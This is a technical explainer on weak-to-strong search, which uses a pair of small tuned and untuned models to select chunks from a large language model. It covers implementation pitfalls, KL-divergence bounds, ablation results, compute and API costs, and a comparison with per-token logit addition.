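The three models often process *x* and *y* differently, which the pseudocode doesn't show. Most of the work in implementing the search is handling these differences.

Each family of chat models uses its own prompt template, with special markers around the user's message and before the answer. The example in Zhou and colleagues' published code uses the Zephyr pair to guide Llama 3 8B Instruct. It stores the user's raw question and formats it twice, with Llama's template for the large model and Zephyr's for the small ones. The tuned and untuned small models get the same template so that formatting differences don't affect the score.

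The large and small models can also receive prompts with different content. To get a large pretrained model to write film reviews, Zhou and colleagues put "Here is a movie review from imdb:" before the review's opening words. For summaries, they gave it two worked examples before the post. The small models didn't need these additions because they had already learned the format in fine-tuning.

When the vocabularies differ, L counts the large model's tokens, and the small models may split the same text into more or fewer.

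A chunk of exactly L tokens can end in the middle of a word. Suppose the large model has written "an unbeliev" and would continue with "able". The small models have to encode the fragment with whatever pieces their vocabulary offers, probably not the ones they would use for the whole word. Both then assign the fragment a low likelihood. Much of this effect cancels in the subtraction, but the remainder adds noise to the score. The pseudocode has no rule for this. The simplest precaution is to encode the whole response again in every round, instead of encoding only the new chunk and attaching it, so that the score is corrected once the word is complete. This doesn't help a candidate that the search has already dropped. An implementation can also leave the unfinished word out of the scoring while keeping its tokens for the large model to continue from. This is worth doing with chunks of 5 tokens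 but matters much less with chunks of 100.

In theory, scoring the special token that ends a response replaces the expected reward with the actual one. Converting the large model's tokens to text usually removes special tokens, so an implementation should add the small models' own end token before scoring a finished response. Otherwise, it scores the text as if it were unfinished. The implementation also needs a maximum length, because the pseudocode runs until every response ends by itself. The example code stops at 128 new tokens, which allows at most five rounds at L = 30.

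Read literally, the pseudocode also gives each finished response K empty chunks, which makes K identical copies. It collects the candidates in a set, where identical members count once, but a program that uses an ordinary list has to remove the copies itself. Otherwise, round four in the table would have had two copies of the finished 2.9, which would have taken both places, and the search would have ended there and missed the 3.3. The program must not merge the W empty responses at the start, however, or a search with W = 8 and K = 2 would begin with two candidates instead of sixteen.

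In each round, a program using the large model through an API sends the prompt plus each surviving response in turn and requests K continuations of at most L tokens. The API must also indicate whether each continuation stopped because the response was complete or because it reached the limit. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Zhou and colleagues used long chunks of 100 tokens because the API kept nothing in memory between calls, so the model had to process the whole text again each time. Sending text also creates a version of the split-word problem. If a chunk ends partway through a word, the service encodes the fragment afresh and may continue it oddly. Someone who runs the large model locally can avoid this by passing back the model's own tokens instead of text.

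### How far the output can drift

The large model writes every chunk of the output, but the selection makes some texts much more common than they would otherwise be. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the large model measures this change in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

For W = 1, a limit on the divergence follows from a short argument. Rank all the chunks the large model might write next by their score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a chunk at 0.9 beats 90% of what the model would write. A single random sample is equally likely to have any rank *u*. The best of K samples has the density *K u*<sup>K−1</sup>, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between these two distributions is

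$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln\left(K u^{K-1}\right) du = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this amount is an upper limit on the divergence for best-of-N, although several earlier papers treated it as the exact value. They also proved that the limit for blockwise selection is this amount multiplied by the average number of chunks in a response.

With K = 16, the limit is 1.84 nats per chunk. Best-of-16 makes one selection, so its total limit is also 1.84 nats. A search with W = 1 and K = 16 over ten chunks can reach 18.4. Since e<sup>1.84</sup> is about 6, best-of-16 makes the texts it returns at most about six times as probable, on a geometric average, as they are under plain sampling. For the ten-chunk search, the limit is about a hundred million times. That ratio is less extreme than it seems because any particular long text is extremely improbable to begin with. Over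 300 tokens, 18.4 nats is 0.06 per token, while over 50 tokens it is 0.37, a much stronger push.

Over ten chunks, the limit is 1.9 nats for K = 2, 6.4 for K = 4 and 12.0 for K = 8. Quadrupling the number of samples from 2 to 8 therefore raises the limit about sixfold.

The actual divergence can be much lower than the formula gives. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Always choosing the better output produces a divergence of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the K samples are nearly always different. With chunks of five tokens in a predictable passage, several samples will be identical, and choosing among those has no effect.

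The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from. Even a useless pair of small models can't push the output past the limit, though it can certainly choose the worst of what lies within it. "The large model" here also means the model as sampled. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for most models, which already favours the likelier tokens, and allowed only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. For the Llama 3 chat models, they used a temperature of 0.6. (They also list the number of allowed tokens for those models as 1, presumably a slip, since it would make all K samples identical.)

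*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of the numbers in use. Its method picks 16-token blocks with W = 1 and aims to raise whichever of several rewards is lowest. Applying the formula to responses of about fifteen blocks gave:

| K | Limit on divergence (nats) | Lowest of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
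| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

Going from 2 to 4 samples increased the reward by 0.27 and the possible drift by 6.6 nats. Going from 8 to 16 increased the reward by half as much and the possible drift by 9.6 nats. In the same comparison, a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning had a very high divergence even though it wrote only one response per prompt, so tuning the large model is not necessarily the more conservative choice.

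For W above 1, counting the large model's samples gives a cruder limit. The search can return a response only if the large model has generated it. The model samples the first chunk WK times, then samples each later chunk at most K times for each surviving copy of the text before it. A response of *m* chunks can therefore be at most W × K<sup>m</sup> times as probable under the search as under the large model, so the divergence is at most ln W + *m* ln K, with *m* averaged over responses.

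K counts once per chunk in this expression, and W counts once in total. With sixteen candidates per round and ten chunks, the limits are:

| W, K | Limit on divergence by counting (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1, 16 | 27.7 |
| 2, 8 | 21.5 |
| 4, 4 | 15.2 |
| 8, 2 | 9.0 |
| 16, 1 | 2.8 |

For W = 1, the limit from Beirami and colleagues is tighter, at 18.4. All five settings sample the same number of chunks per round, but a larger W greatly reduces how far the output can move from the large model.

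### What the 2024 ablations found

Zhou and colleagues varied the settings on the two tasks for which they had trained GPT-2 pairs, film reviews and summaries. They measured the results with a gold reward, the score of a separate model that stood in for human judgement. For reviews, the gold reward is the log-odds that a classifier considers the text positive, so 4.6 means odds of about 100 to 1. The table below gives the average over three runs for every way of dividing sixteen candidates per round, with chunks of 5 tokens:

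| W, K | Reviews, GPT-2 XL | Reviews, Llama 2 7B | Reviews, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, GPT-2 XL | Summaries, Llama 2 7B | Summaries, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 16 | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.20 | −0.20 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 2, 8 | 4.62 | 4.12 | 4.25 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 1.93 |
| 4, 4 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 4.20 | 0.63 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| 8, 2 | 4.36 | 3.75 | 4.02 | 1.01 | 1.65 | 1.98 |
| 16, 1 | 3.57 | 3.12 | 3.16 | −0.22 | 1.08 | 1.46 |

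Zhou and colleagues conclude that reviews do best with W, K = 1, 16 and summaries with 8, 2. The conclusion about summaries holds up well, although Llama 3 8B did marginally better with 4, 4. For reviews, 2, 8 scored slightly higher than 1, 16 on all three models in the table, and 1, 16 scored higher only on GPT-2 Large, by 4.89 to 4.87. Differences this small over three runs are best treated as ties. The results suggest that, on reviews, keeping two responses instead of one makes little difference to the score, but keeping eight starts to lower it.

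The last row, K = 1, is best-of-16, since the search discards nothing along the way. It is the worst setting for reviews on every model, and for summaries it is the worst or within a few hundredths of the worst. Most of the improvement comes from raising K from 1 to 2. With K = 2 the search discards only half the candidates in each round, yet the score for GPT-2 XL's summaries rises from −0.22 to 1.01.

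Sampling more can make summaries worse. With W fixed at 1, raising K from 4 to 16 lowered the reward on all four models, for instance from 1.95 to 1.68 on Llama 3 8B. When the search kept two responses and sampled two chunks for each (W = 2, K = 2), it scored 2.00 on that model. This setting beat W = 1, K = 16 on all four models with a quarter of the candidates. On reviews, a larger K helped every time.

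Zhou and colleagues suggest that keeping several responses helps the search avoid local optima, which are openings that score well but lead to poor summaries. This is plausible because a summary's quality depends on which facts it includes by the end, and five tokens reveal little about that, whereas a cheerful review is usually cheerful from the start. But under the drift limits, a larger W in this table always comes with a smaller K, which makes selection milder in every round. Some of the benefit credited to keeping more responses may therefore come from selecting less aggressively. The experiments can't fully separate the two effects, though W does help by itself. With K held at 2, raising W from 1 to 4 increased the score of Llama 3 8B's summaries from 1.73 to 2.06, and a further increase to 8 lowered it to 1.98.

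In tests with W, K = 4, 4 and chunks of up to about 50 tokens, shorter chunks worked better for reviews, while intermediate lengths worked best for summaries. With very short chunks, the search scores a summary on too little text, and with very long ones it has few chances to discard candidates.

### What to try first

Zhou and colleagues used four combinations of settings in their main experiments:

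| Task and large model | W, K, L |
|---|---|
| Reviews and summaries, all large models | 4, 4, 5 |
| Chat, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | 4, 4, 30 |
| Chat, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 2, 2, 30 |
| Chat, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2, 2, 100 |

They say they did not meaningfully tune the 4, 4, 5 settings. The ablations support this, since setting W and K to 8 and 2 would have given GPT-2 XL clearly better summaries. The published ablations cover only the two GPT-2 tasks, so there is no comparable evidence that 30 is a good chunk length for chat. The 70-billion-parameter models use a smaller W and K, which reduces the amount of text they have to generate.

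For a new task, W = K = 4 is a sensible starting point. On reviews, it scored within 0.1 of the best way to divide sixteen candidates between W and K, for every model. On summaries, it was close to the best for the two Llama models but about 0.4 behind for the two GPT-2 models. When the large model is expensive to run, W = K = 2 is the obvious first choice, and the example code uses it with L = 30 even for Llama 3 8B. Chunks of 30 tokens suit answers of a few hundred tokens, and chunks of 5 to 10 suit outputs of a sentence or two. L = 100 is a compromise made to suit the API. A 300-token answer then has only three chunks, so the search can discard candidates at just two points before the final choice, which makes the method close to best-of-N.

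From there, how to adjust the settings depends on what the small models were tuned for. If that quality shows in almost any fragment, as tone or politeness does, it makes sense to lower W, raise K and shorten the chunks. If it depends on the whole answer, as coverage or a coherent argument does, a larger W with K = 2 and longer chunks will probably work better.

A small trial is a better guide than these rules. A user can take one or two hundred typical prompts and compare (W, K) settings of (1, 16), (4, 4) and (8, 2), keeping L the same so that each setting samples about the same amount of text. The results have to be graded by something other than the log-ratio, because the search will raise the log-ratio whether or not the answers improve. If the log-ratio rises from one setting to the next while the grades fall, the selection is too strong and can be weakened with a smaller K or longer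 chunks. The trial should also include (16, 1). If its grades are equally good, scoring unfinished responses isn't helping, and best-of-16 will work as well and is simpler to program.

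## Counting the compute

Best-of-16 takes about as much compute as a search with sixteen candidates per round, though it may be simpler to program. In both methods, the large model writes about sixteen tokens for every token the user sees, and the small models score all of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore always set N equal to W × K to make their comparisons fair.

### Operations per token

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is a small part of the total when texts are short. The counts below are calculated from this rule, not measured.

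If the large model has 70 billion parameters, plain sampling takes 140 billion operations per token. With W = K = 2, the search generates four candidate tokens from the large model for each token of the response, which takes 560 billion operations. Two small models with 7 billion parameters each process all four candidates, which adds 112 billion. The total is 672 billion, which is 4.8 times as many as plain sampling and the same as best-of-4. Per-token logit addition generates only one response and runs each model once per token, which takes 168 billion operations, or 1.2 times as many as plain sampling.

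If the large model has *B* parameters and each small model has *s*, the search costs

$$WK\left(1 + \frac{2s}{B}\right)$$

times as much as plain sampling. Logit addition costs the part in brackets.

For a 7-billion-parameter model with two 124-million-parameter guides and WK = 16, the formula gives 16.6 times the compute of plain sampling. The large model's own sampling accounts for 16 of that, so smaller guides would save almost nothing. In the chat experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter pairs to guide Llama 2 7B with sixteen candidates, which takes 48 times the compute of plain sampling. The guides account for two thirds of that because each is as large as the model it guides. Guides can also add a large share of the compute when the main model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it uses 14 billion, a 7-billion-parameter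 pair doubles the compute for every candidate.

A long prompt lowers the ratio, because each model needs to process the prompt only once for all the candidates. With a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the ratio falls from 4.8 to 3.8. With a 5,000-token prompt and the same answer, it falls to 1.5.

These figures assume that the small models process each token only once, storing intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. But the simplest way to handle words split between chunks is to encode the whole response again each round, which gives up that saving. Over ten rounds, the small models then process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 chunks per candidate instead of 10. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this raises their compute from 0.8 to 4.4 times that of plain sampling and the total from 4.8 to 8.4 times, not counting the repeated processing of the prompt. Re-encoding only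 the last few tokens before each new chunk avoids most of this extra compute.

### Elapsed time

By operations, logit addition looks like the bargain. A single user waiting for an answer will often find the opposite.

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB. The hardware has to fetch all of those weights from memory for each token it generates, and when it generates a single response, it spends much more time fetching than calculating. Four candidate responses generated together can share each fetch, so they take little longer than one.

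The small models have a further advantage in the search because they only score text that the large model has already written, so each can process a whole chunk for all the candidates in one pass. Generating a 30-token chunk requires fetching the large model's weights 30 times, or 4,200 GB in total. Scoring it requires fetching the two small models' weights once, which adds 28 GB, less than 1%. Logit addition needs both small models' logits to choose each token, so their weights must be fetched 30 times, which adds 840 GB, or 20%.

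The same arithmetic for some of the 2024 settings, with plain sampling as 1, gives:

| Large model | Small models | W, K, L | Search, operations | Search, weights fetched | Logit addition, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7B each | 2, 2, 30 | 4.8 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B each | 4, 4, 30 | 48 | 1.07 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 124M each | 4, 4, 5 | 16.6 | 1.01 | vocabularies differ |
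| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 124M each | 4, 4, 5 | 18.6 | 1.03 | 1.2 |

The number of weights fetched gives only a lower limit on time. In the second row, each small model scores 480 tokens at once, and that calculation takes longer than fetching the weights, so the real delay is probably well above 7%.

The one relevant timing comes from Liu and colleagues' September 2024 paper on integrated value guidance. They ran Llama-2-70b-chat with guidance from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu models and compared methods on an instruction-following task. Chunk-level search with W, K, L = 2, 2, 30 took only slightly longer than unguided sampling, while logit addition took much longer. They attribute the slowness of logit addition to how often it has to run the small models. This agrees with the weight counts. However, they timed a single sample, which gives little information about how the delay varies between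 prompts and none about a server with many users.

### Memory and busy servers

The small models have to fit in memory alongside the large one. Two 7-billion-parameter models add 28 GB to the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model. (If the tuned model is the untuned one plus a small set of added weights, as with the popular tuning method LoRA, the two can share one copy and add closer to 14 GB.) When the large model also has 7 billion parameters, two small models of the same size triple the memory needed for weights. Zhou and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter models on four A100 GPUs and the smaller ones on one.

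The caches also take up memory, and the small models can need more than the large one. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 MB per token. Llama 2 7B, the basis of the Tulu pair, has only 32 layers but stores 32 keys and 32 values per token in each, so each of the two small models needs 0.52 MB per token.

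Toward the end of a 500-token answer to a 200-token prompt, a search with settings 2, 2, 30 holds two long prefixes and four new chunks in memory, about 1,260 tokens if the cache stores shared tokens only once. The cache then takes about 0.4 GB for the large model and about 1.3 GB for the two small ones. Best-of-4 holds the prompt and four full responses, or 2,200 tokens, in the large model's cache. These amounts are small for one user, but they add up on a server with hundreds of users.

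The search also loses most of its speed advantage on a busy server. Parallel candidates add little time when the hardware would otherwise be waiting for memory, but a busy server already fills that time by writing many users' answers in the same pass. Suppose a server can write 64 responses at once before it slows down. It can then serve 64 users with plain sampling, 16 with W = K = 2, and only 4 with W = K = 4, before counting the small models. At full load, operation counts are the better way to compare the methods, and logit addition's count is lower, at 1.2 against the search's 4.8.

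### Paying for a model through an API

Users of a hosted model pay for tokens instead of hardware, and the search must resend the growing answer every round. Zhou and colleagues therefore used long chunks with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

With the same 200-token prompt and 500-token answer, L = 100 gives five rounds. For each kept response, the service reads 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens of context, 2,000 in total. At L = 30 there are seventeen rounds and the total is 7,480. An ordinary call reads only the 200-token prompt. Over a long answer, halving the chunk length roughly doubles the number of tokens read.

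In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a documentation page with prices for the company's Claude models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token on every model. Applying that ratio to W = K = 2, without any caching, gives these costs:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost relative to one plain call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 200 | 500 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.8 |
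| Search, L = 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5.2 |
| Search, L = 30 | 14,960 | 2,000 | 9.2 |

This assumes that one request can return several continuations. If the service returns only one per request, the search must send each context K times. Its costs then rise to 6.7 and 14.8, while the cost of best-of-4 rises only to 4.0. So the search and best-of-N can differ greatly in price through an API, even though they use the same compute on one's own hardware.

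Services now keep caches between calls. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (October 2024) introduced a 50% discount on input the company's models had recently processed. The discounts have since grown. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and at most 0.1 times to reuse it. Anthropic uses the same two multipliers for most models with its standard five-minute cache.

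Caching saves little in the short example. OpenAI caches nothing below 1,024 tokens on those models, and the longest context in the example is 680. Anthropic's minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Even with a minimum of 512, caching saves nothing at L = 100, because only the last round is long enough and no later round can reuse it. At L = 30, the last six rounds are long enough, so the 7,480 tokens would cost about as much as 5,000 at full price.

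Caching matters much more with a long prompt. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and documents and L = 100, the service processes 26,000 input tokens over five rounds for each kept response. OpenAI's automatic caching stores text up to the latest message from the user, developer or a tool, but not the model's unfinished answer. Storing the prompt once, reusing it four times and paying full price for the growing answer costs as much as 9,250 ordinary input tokens, compared with 5,000 for a single plain call.

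Caching has practical limits. Anthropic makes a cache entry available only once the first response has begun, so first-round requests sent together can't reuse one another's cache. OpenAI stores caches on individual machines and may send requests to other machines when traffic passes 15 requests a minute, and a search with W = 2 and L = 30 makes 34 requests for one answer. A cheaper request also isn't necessarily much faster. In a test in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, cached requests were 7% faster for prompts of 1,024 tokens, while the time to the first token fell by 67% for prompts above 150,000 tokens.

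A bigger obstacle is that some services no longer let the user start the model's answer. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 return an error if a request contains the beginning of the reply, and Anthropic tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. The search could ask the model, in an ordinary message, to continue a given text, but the model might repeat the text or start a new answer. Fable 5.1 also adjusts how much it reasons before responding, and the user can't turn this off. Each of the seventeen requests for 30 tokens could therefore involve a lot of extra reasoning.

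### When tuning becomes cheaper

Tuning the large model costs a lot once, after which each answer costs about as much as before. The search has little or no initial cost if a suitable pair is available, but it costs more on every query. The break-even number of queries is

$$N = \frac{F_{\text{large}} - F_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{tuned}}}$$

where the two *F* terms are the costs of tuning the large model and of obtaining the pair, and the two *c* terms are the costs per query of the search and of the tuned large model. All four must be in the same unit, whether that is operations, machine-hours or money.

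Suppose the tuning data consists of 60,000 preference pairs, and each answer with its prompt is 700 tokens long, for a total of 84 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass and four for working out how to change the weights. DPO adds two more for running the untuned copy. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the total is about 4.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

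Answering a 200-token prompt without search takes 9.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and a search with W = K = 2 and two public 7-billion-parameter models takes 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Dividing the compute needed to tune the large model by the difference gives a break-even point of about 173,000 queries, after which the search has used more compute than tuning would have. A service that answers 10,000 queries a day would reach that point in under three weeks. If the developer also had to tune the small pair on the same data, that would use up a tenth of the compute saved by not tuning the large model, and the break-even point would fall to about 156,000 queries.

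The direct-tuning recipe of Zhou and colleagues also includes a round of supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, which would raise the break-even point from 173,000 queries to about 303,000. Real projects rarely succeed on the first run, and ten full-size DPO attempts would put the break-even point at 1.7 million queries. Engineers' time may also cost more than the computing.

On lightly used hardware, the result can be very different. Suppose tuning takes as much machine time as writing 10,000 plain answers one at a time, and the search makes each answer take 1% longer. Tuning then saves machine time overall only after a million answers. Timing both methods at the expected load is therefore a better guide than operation counts alone.

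A team with four GPUs may have enough memory to run the search but not for ordinary full fine-tuning, regardless of the number of queries. Full fine-tuning keeps the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages in memory, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. For 70 billion parameters that is 1.1 TB, while the search takes 168 GB plus caches.

The developer also has to spend the tuning compute again whenever the large model changes, while the same small pair can guide the replacement. A tuned model that is retired after 100,000 queries never reaches a break-even point of 173,000. On hosted services, the developer may not control when a model is retired. OpenAI, for example, retires fine-tuned models together with the models they came from.

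OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning on its self-serve platform. Organizations that had never tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to create new tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. If a customer can't tune a hosted model, there is no break-even to calculate. If the service also doesn't support continuing a partial answer, the search won't work either, but best-of-N still will because it needs only complete responses.

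## How the search differs from adding logits token by token

Per-token logit addition and weak-to-strong search use the same two small models. Logit addition uses them to change the distribution from which the large model draws each token. The search uses them later, to select among several texts sampled from the large model's unchanged distribution.

### The formula

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced the method as emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, called it proxy tuning. All three models process the response so far, and the next token comes from

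$$\pi_{\text{add}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left[\,\ell_{\text{base}} + \alpha\left(\ell^* - \ell_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

where each ℓ is one model's list of logits for the whole vocabulary and α is the strength. At α = 0 the large model writes as usual. Both papers used α = 1 for their main results. (Zhou and colleagues write the strength as 1/β.) A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant at each position, and softmax ignores constants, so the formula can also be written with probabilities:

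$$\pi_{\text{add}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The normalizer $Z_t$ makes the probabilities at position *t* sum to one. Adding logits uses the fraction to reweight every possible next token, while the search sums the fraction's logarithm over a response and uses the total to rank text that has already been generated.

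Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities. The small tuned model favours cities, because the question asks for a place, but doesn't favour the correct city. The ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities therefore raises cities and lowers years. The large pretrained model has learned the facts but doesn't reliably answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

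### One word under both methods

Suppose that, partway through a film review, the large model gives "love" a probability of 1%, "hate" 60%, and all other words together 39%. The small models' log-ratios are +3 for "love", −2 for "hate" and 0 for the rest, which means that tuning the small model made "love" about twenty times as probable and "hate" about a seventh as probable.

With α = 1, addition multiplies 0.01 by e³ to get 0.201, and 0.60 by e⁻² to get 0.081. The other words keep their 0.39. The total is 0.672, and dividing by it gives "love" about 30%. The last column below shows a search that samples sixteen single tokens and keeps the one with the highest score:

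| Next word | Large model | Addition, α = 0.5 | Addition, α = 1 | Addition, α = 2 | Search, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1% | 7% | 30% | 91% | 15% |
| hate | 60% | 34% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| other words | 39% | 59% | 58% | 9% | 85% |

The search picks "love" whenever the word is among its samples, but sixteen samples include it only 15% of the time. Adding logits produces "love" 30% of the time with one sample, and the search would need 36 samples to match that. Zhou and colleagues mostly sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes rare words rarer still and would reduce the 15% to below 5%.

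But the search avoids "hate" more reliably than addition does. It returns "hate" only if all sixteen samples are "hate", which happens about 0.03% of the time, whereas addition at α = 1 still writes it 12% of the time. So the search is good at avoiding outputs that the large model often produces, but poor at producing outputs that the large model almost never does.

This matters less than the table suggests when many wordings would work. A review can be positive without "love" at this position, and the search can pick a chunk that praises the acting two sentences later. It matters more when the task needs a specific format. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small model they had tuned on worked solutions to arithmetic problems, where the final answer always followed four hash signs. The large models had not been tuned on this format, but with logit addition, more than 99.7% of their solutions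 used it. If a model hardly ever writes four hash signs, sixteen plain samples from it would usually include no solution in this format for the search to select.

### Looking back at a passage

Logit addition keeps every token it samples without checking the resulting text. If it samples "hate" in a film review, the review continues from there, and later adjustments can only soften what follows. If it samples "love", the large model, which favoured a negative review, may still continue with "how quickly I forgot it". Addition reweights each of those words too, but it can't go back and choose a different opening.

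The search scores the phrase as a whole. "Love" might contribute +3 and the rest of the phrase −5, for a total of −2, so a chunk that calls the film pleasant and scores +1 would beat it. At the end, the search also compares the remaining finished responses.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why the better method depends on the task. Changing a review's sentiment may need only a few word substitutions, and logit addition did better on that task when they chose its strength carefully. A summary depends on longer stretches of text, and the search did better on summarization.

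### Why normalizing each token distorts the whole response

Both methods approximate the same target. Take the tuning objective, which balances reward against drift, and put the large model in the place of the untuned small one. The best distribution over complete responses is then

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

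Setting α = 1 keeps the balance between reward and drift used in tuning the small model, and setting α = 2 halves the penalty for drift.

Computing *Z*(*x*) means summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues normalize at each token and describe this as an approximation. Multiplying the per-token formula over a whole response gives the right numerator, but the denominator is the product of all the $Z_t$, which varies from one response to another, when it should be the single number *Z*(*x*).

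When the large model is identical to the untuned small one and α = 1, their probabilities cancel. Each $Z_t$ is then the sum of the tuned model's probabilities, which is 1, so dividing by it has no effect. When the models differ, $Z_t$ is small wherever the large model gives little probability to the tokens that tuning favours. A small $Z_t$ is a sign that the response has reached a point from which the large model is unlikely to continue well, but normalizing divides by $Z_t$ and so discards this information.

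The two-token example from the discussion of prefix values shows the effect. G+ earns a reward of 2, G− earns 0 and anything that begins with B earns 1. As before, the large model follows G with − 90% of the time, and here it starts with G or B equally often. With α = 1, the distributions are:

| Response | Large model | Addition | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| G− | 45% | 33% | 21% |
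| B+ or B− | 50% | 39% | 62% |

Adding logits token by token produces G as the first token 61% of the time, because its only forecast at that point comes from the small models. The normalizer after G is 0.39, which reflects how badly the large model continues from there, but by then G has already been chosen. The best distribution starts with G 38% of the time. Its average reward is slightly higher (0.96 versus 0.94), and it diverges less from the large model (0.18 nats versus 0.27).

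The search that keeps both G and B gets a higher average reward, 1.34, because it ranks what the large model wrote after G. But it doesn't sample from the best distribution either. It picks the top-scoring candidate instead, which takes many more samples. If it had dropped B after the first token, it would have done worse than addition.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed the same distortion with real text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who were both. They generated 200 completions and scored each both by normalizing at every token and by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. Token-level normalizing gave relatively too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." It favors a word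 such as "a" because the word is likely after either prompt, even though few of the phrases it leads to are likely under both. Chan and colleagues then compared both sets of scores with GPT-2's probabilities for a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. The string-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which was not distinguishable from zero.

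Chan and colleagues correct the distortion with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several partial texts and gives each a weight. When the method draws tokens from a token-level distribution, the weight accumulates the normalizers that plain addition discards. The method periodically resamples the texts, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. In the toy example, a text beginning with G would have a weight of 0.39 after its second token, and one beginning with B would have a weight of 1. With enough partial texts, the results approach the string-level distribution. The method resembles chunk-level beam search, except that it chooses texts at random in proportion to their weights instead of always keeping the top scorers. Chan and colleagues concentrated on averages and products of models, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a tuned-to-untuned ratio.

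### What each method needs from the large model

Adding logits requires the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every token, while the search requires only sampled text from that model. Both methods need the large model to continue a partial response, so neither works with a hosted model that rejects partly written replies.

In early 2024, Liu and colleagues tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5 through an interface that returned only the five highest log-probabilities and could not continue a partial reply, which limited them to one-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news and reweighted the letters A to D, guiding GPT-3.5 with a Llama 2 7B model that they had trained further on relevant articles. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. A chunk-level search could not have run on that interface, because it needs to continue partial text. Where a service allows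 this, the search can request a whole chunk at a time, while adding logits requires adjusting the scores before each token.

The original formula also requires the models to share a vocabulary, because the logits it adds must refer to the same tokens. The search doesn't require this, which Zhou and colleagues presented as an advantage. It was a large advantage in 2024, but researchers have since found ways to add probabilities across vocabularies.

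*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ByteSampler, which converts models to work in bytes. It lists the token sequences that spell the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end, then groups them by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. Three models with different tokens then give probabilities for the same set of bytes, so the formula applies again, and Hayase and colleagues used this method for proxy tuning between models with mismatched tokenizers. ByteSampler works with byte-pair encoding, which most current open-weight models use. The list of sequences stays short, adding 0.72 tokens of computation on average. But this overhead recurs for every byte, and a token usually covers several bytes, so generation is slower than with ordinary tokens.

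Chan and colleagues also work in bytes. Simpler ways of matching vocabularies are riskier for logit addition in particular. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) compares its method with two heuristics, which worked well overall for averaging models' probabilities but failed badly in some cases when multiplying them. Adding logits is a form of multiplying probabilities.

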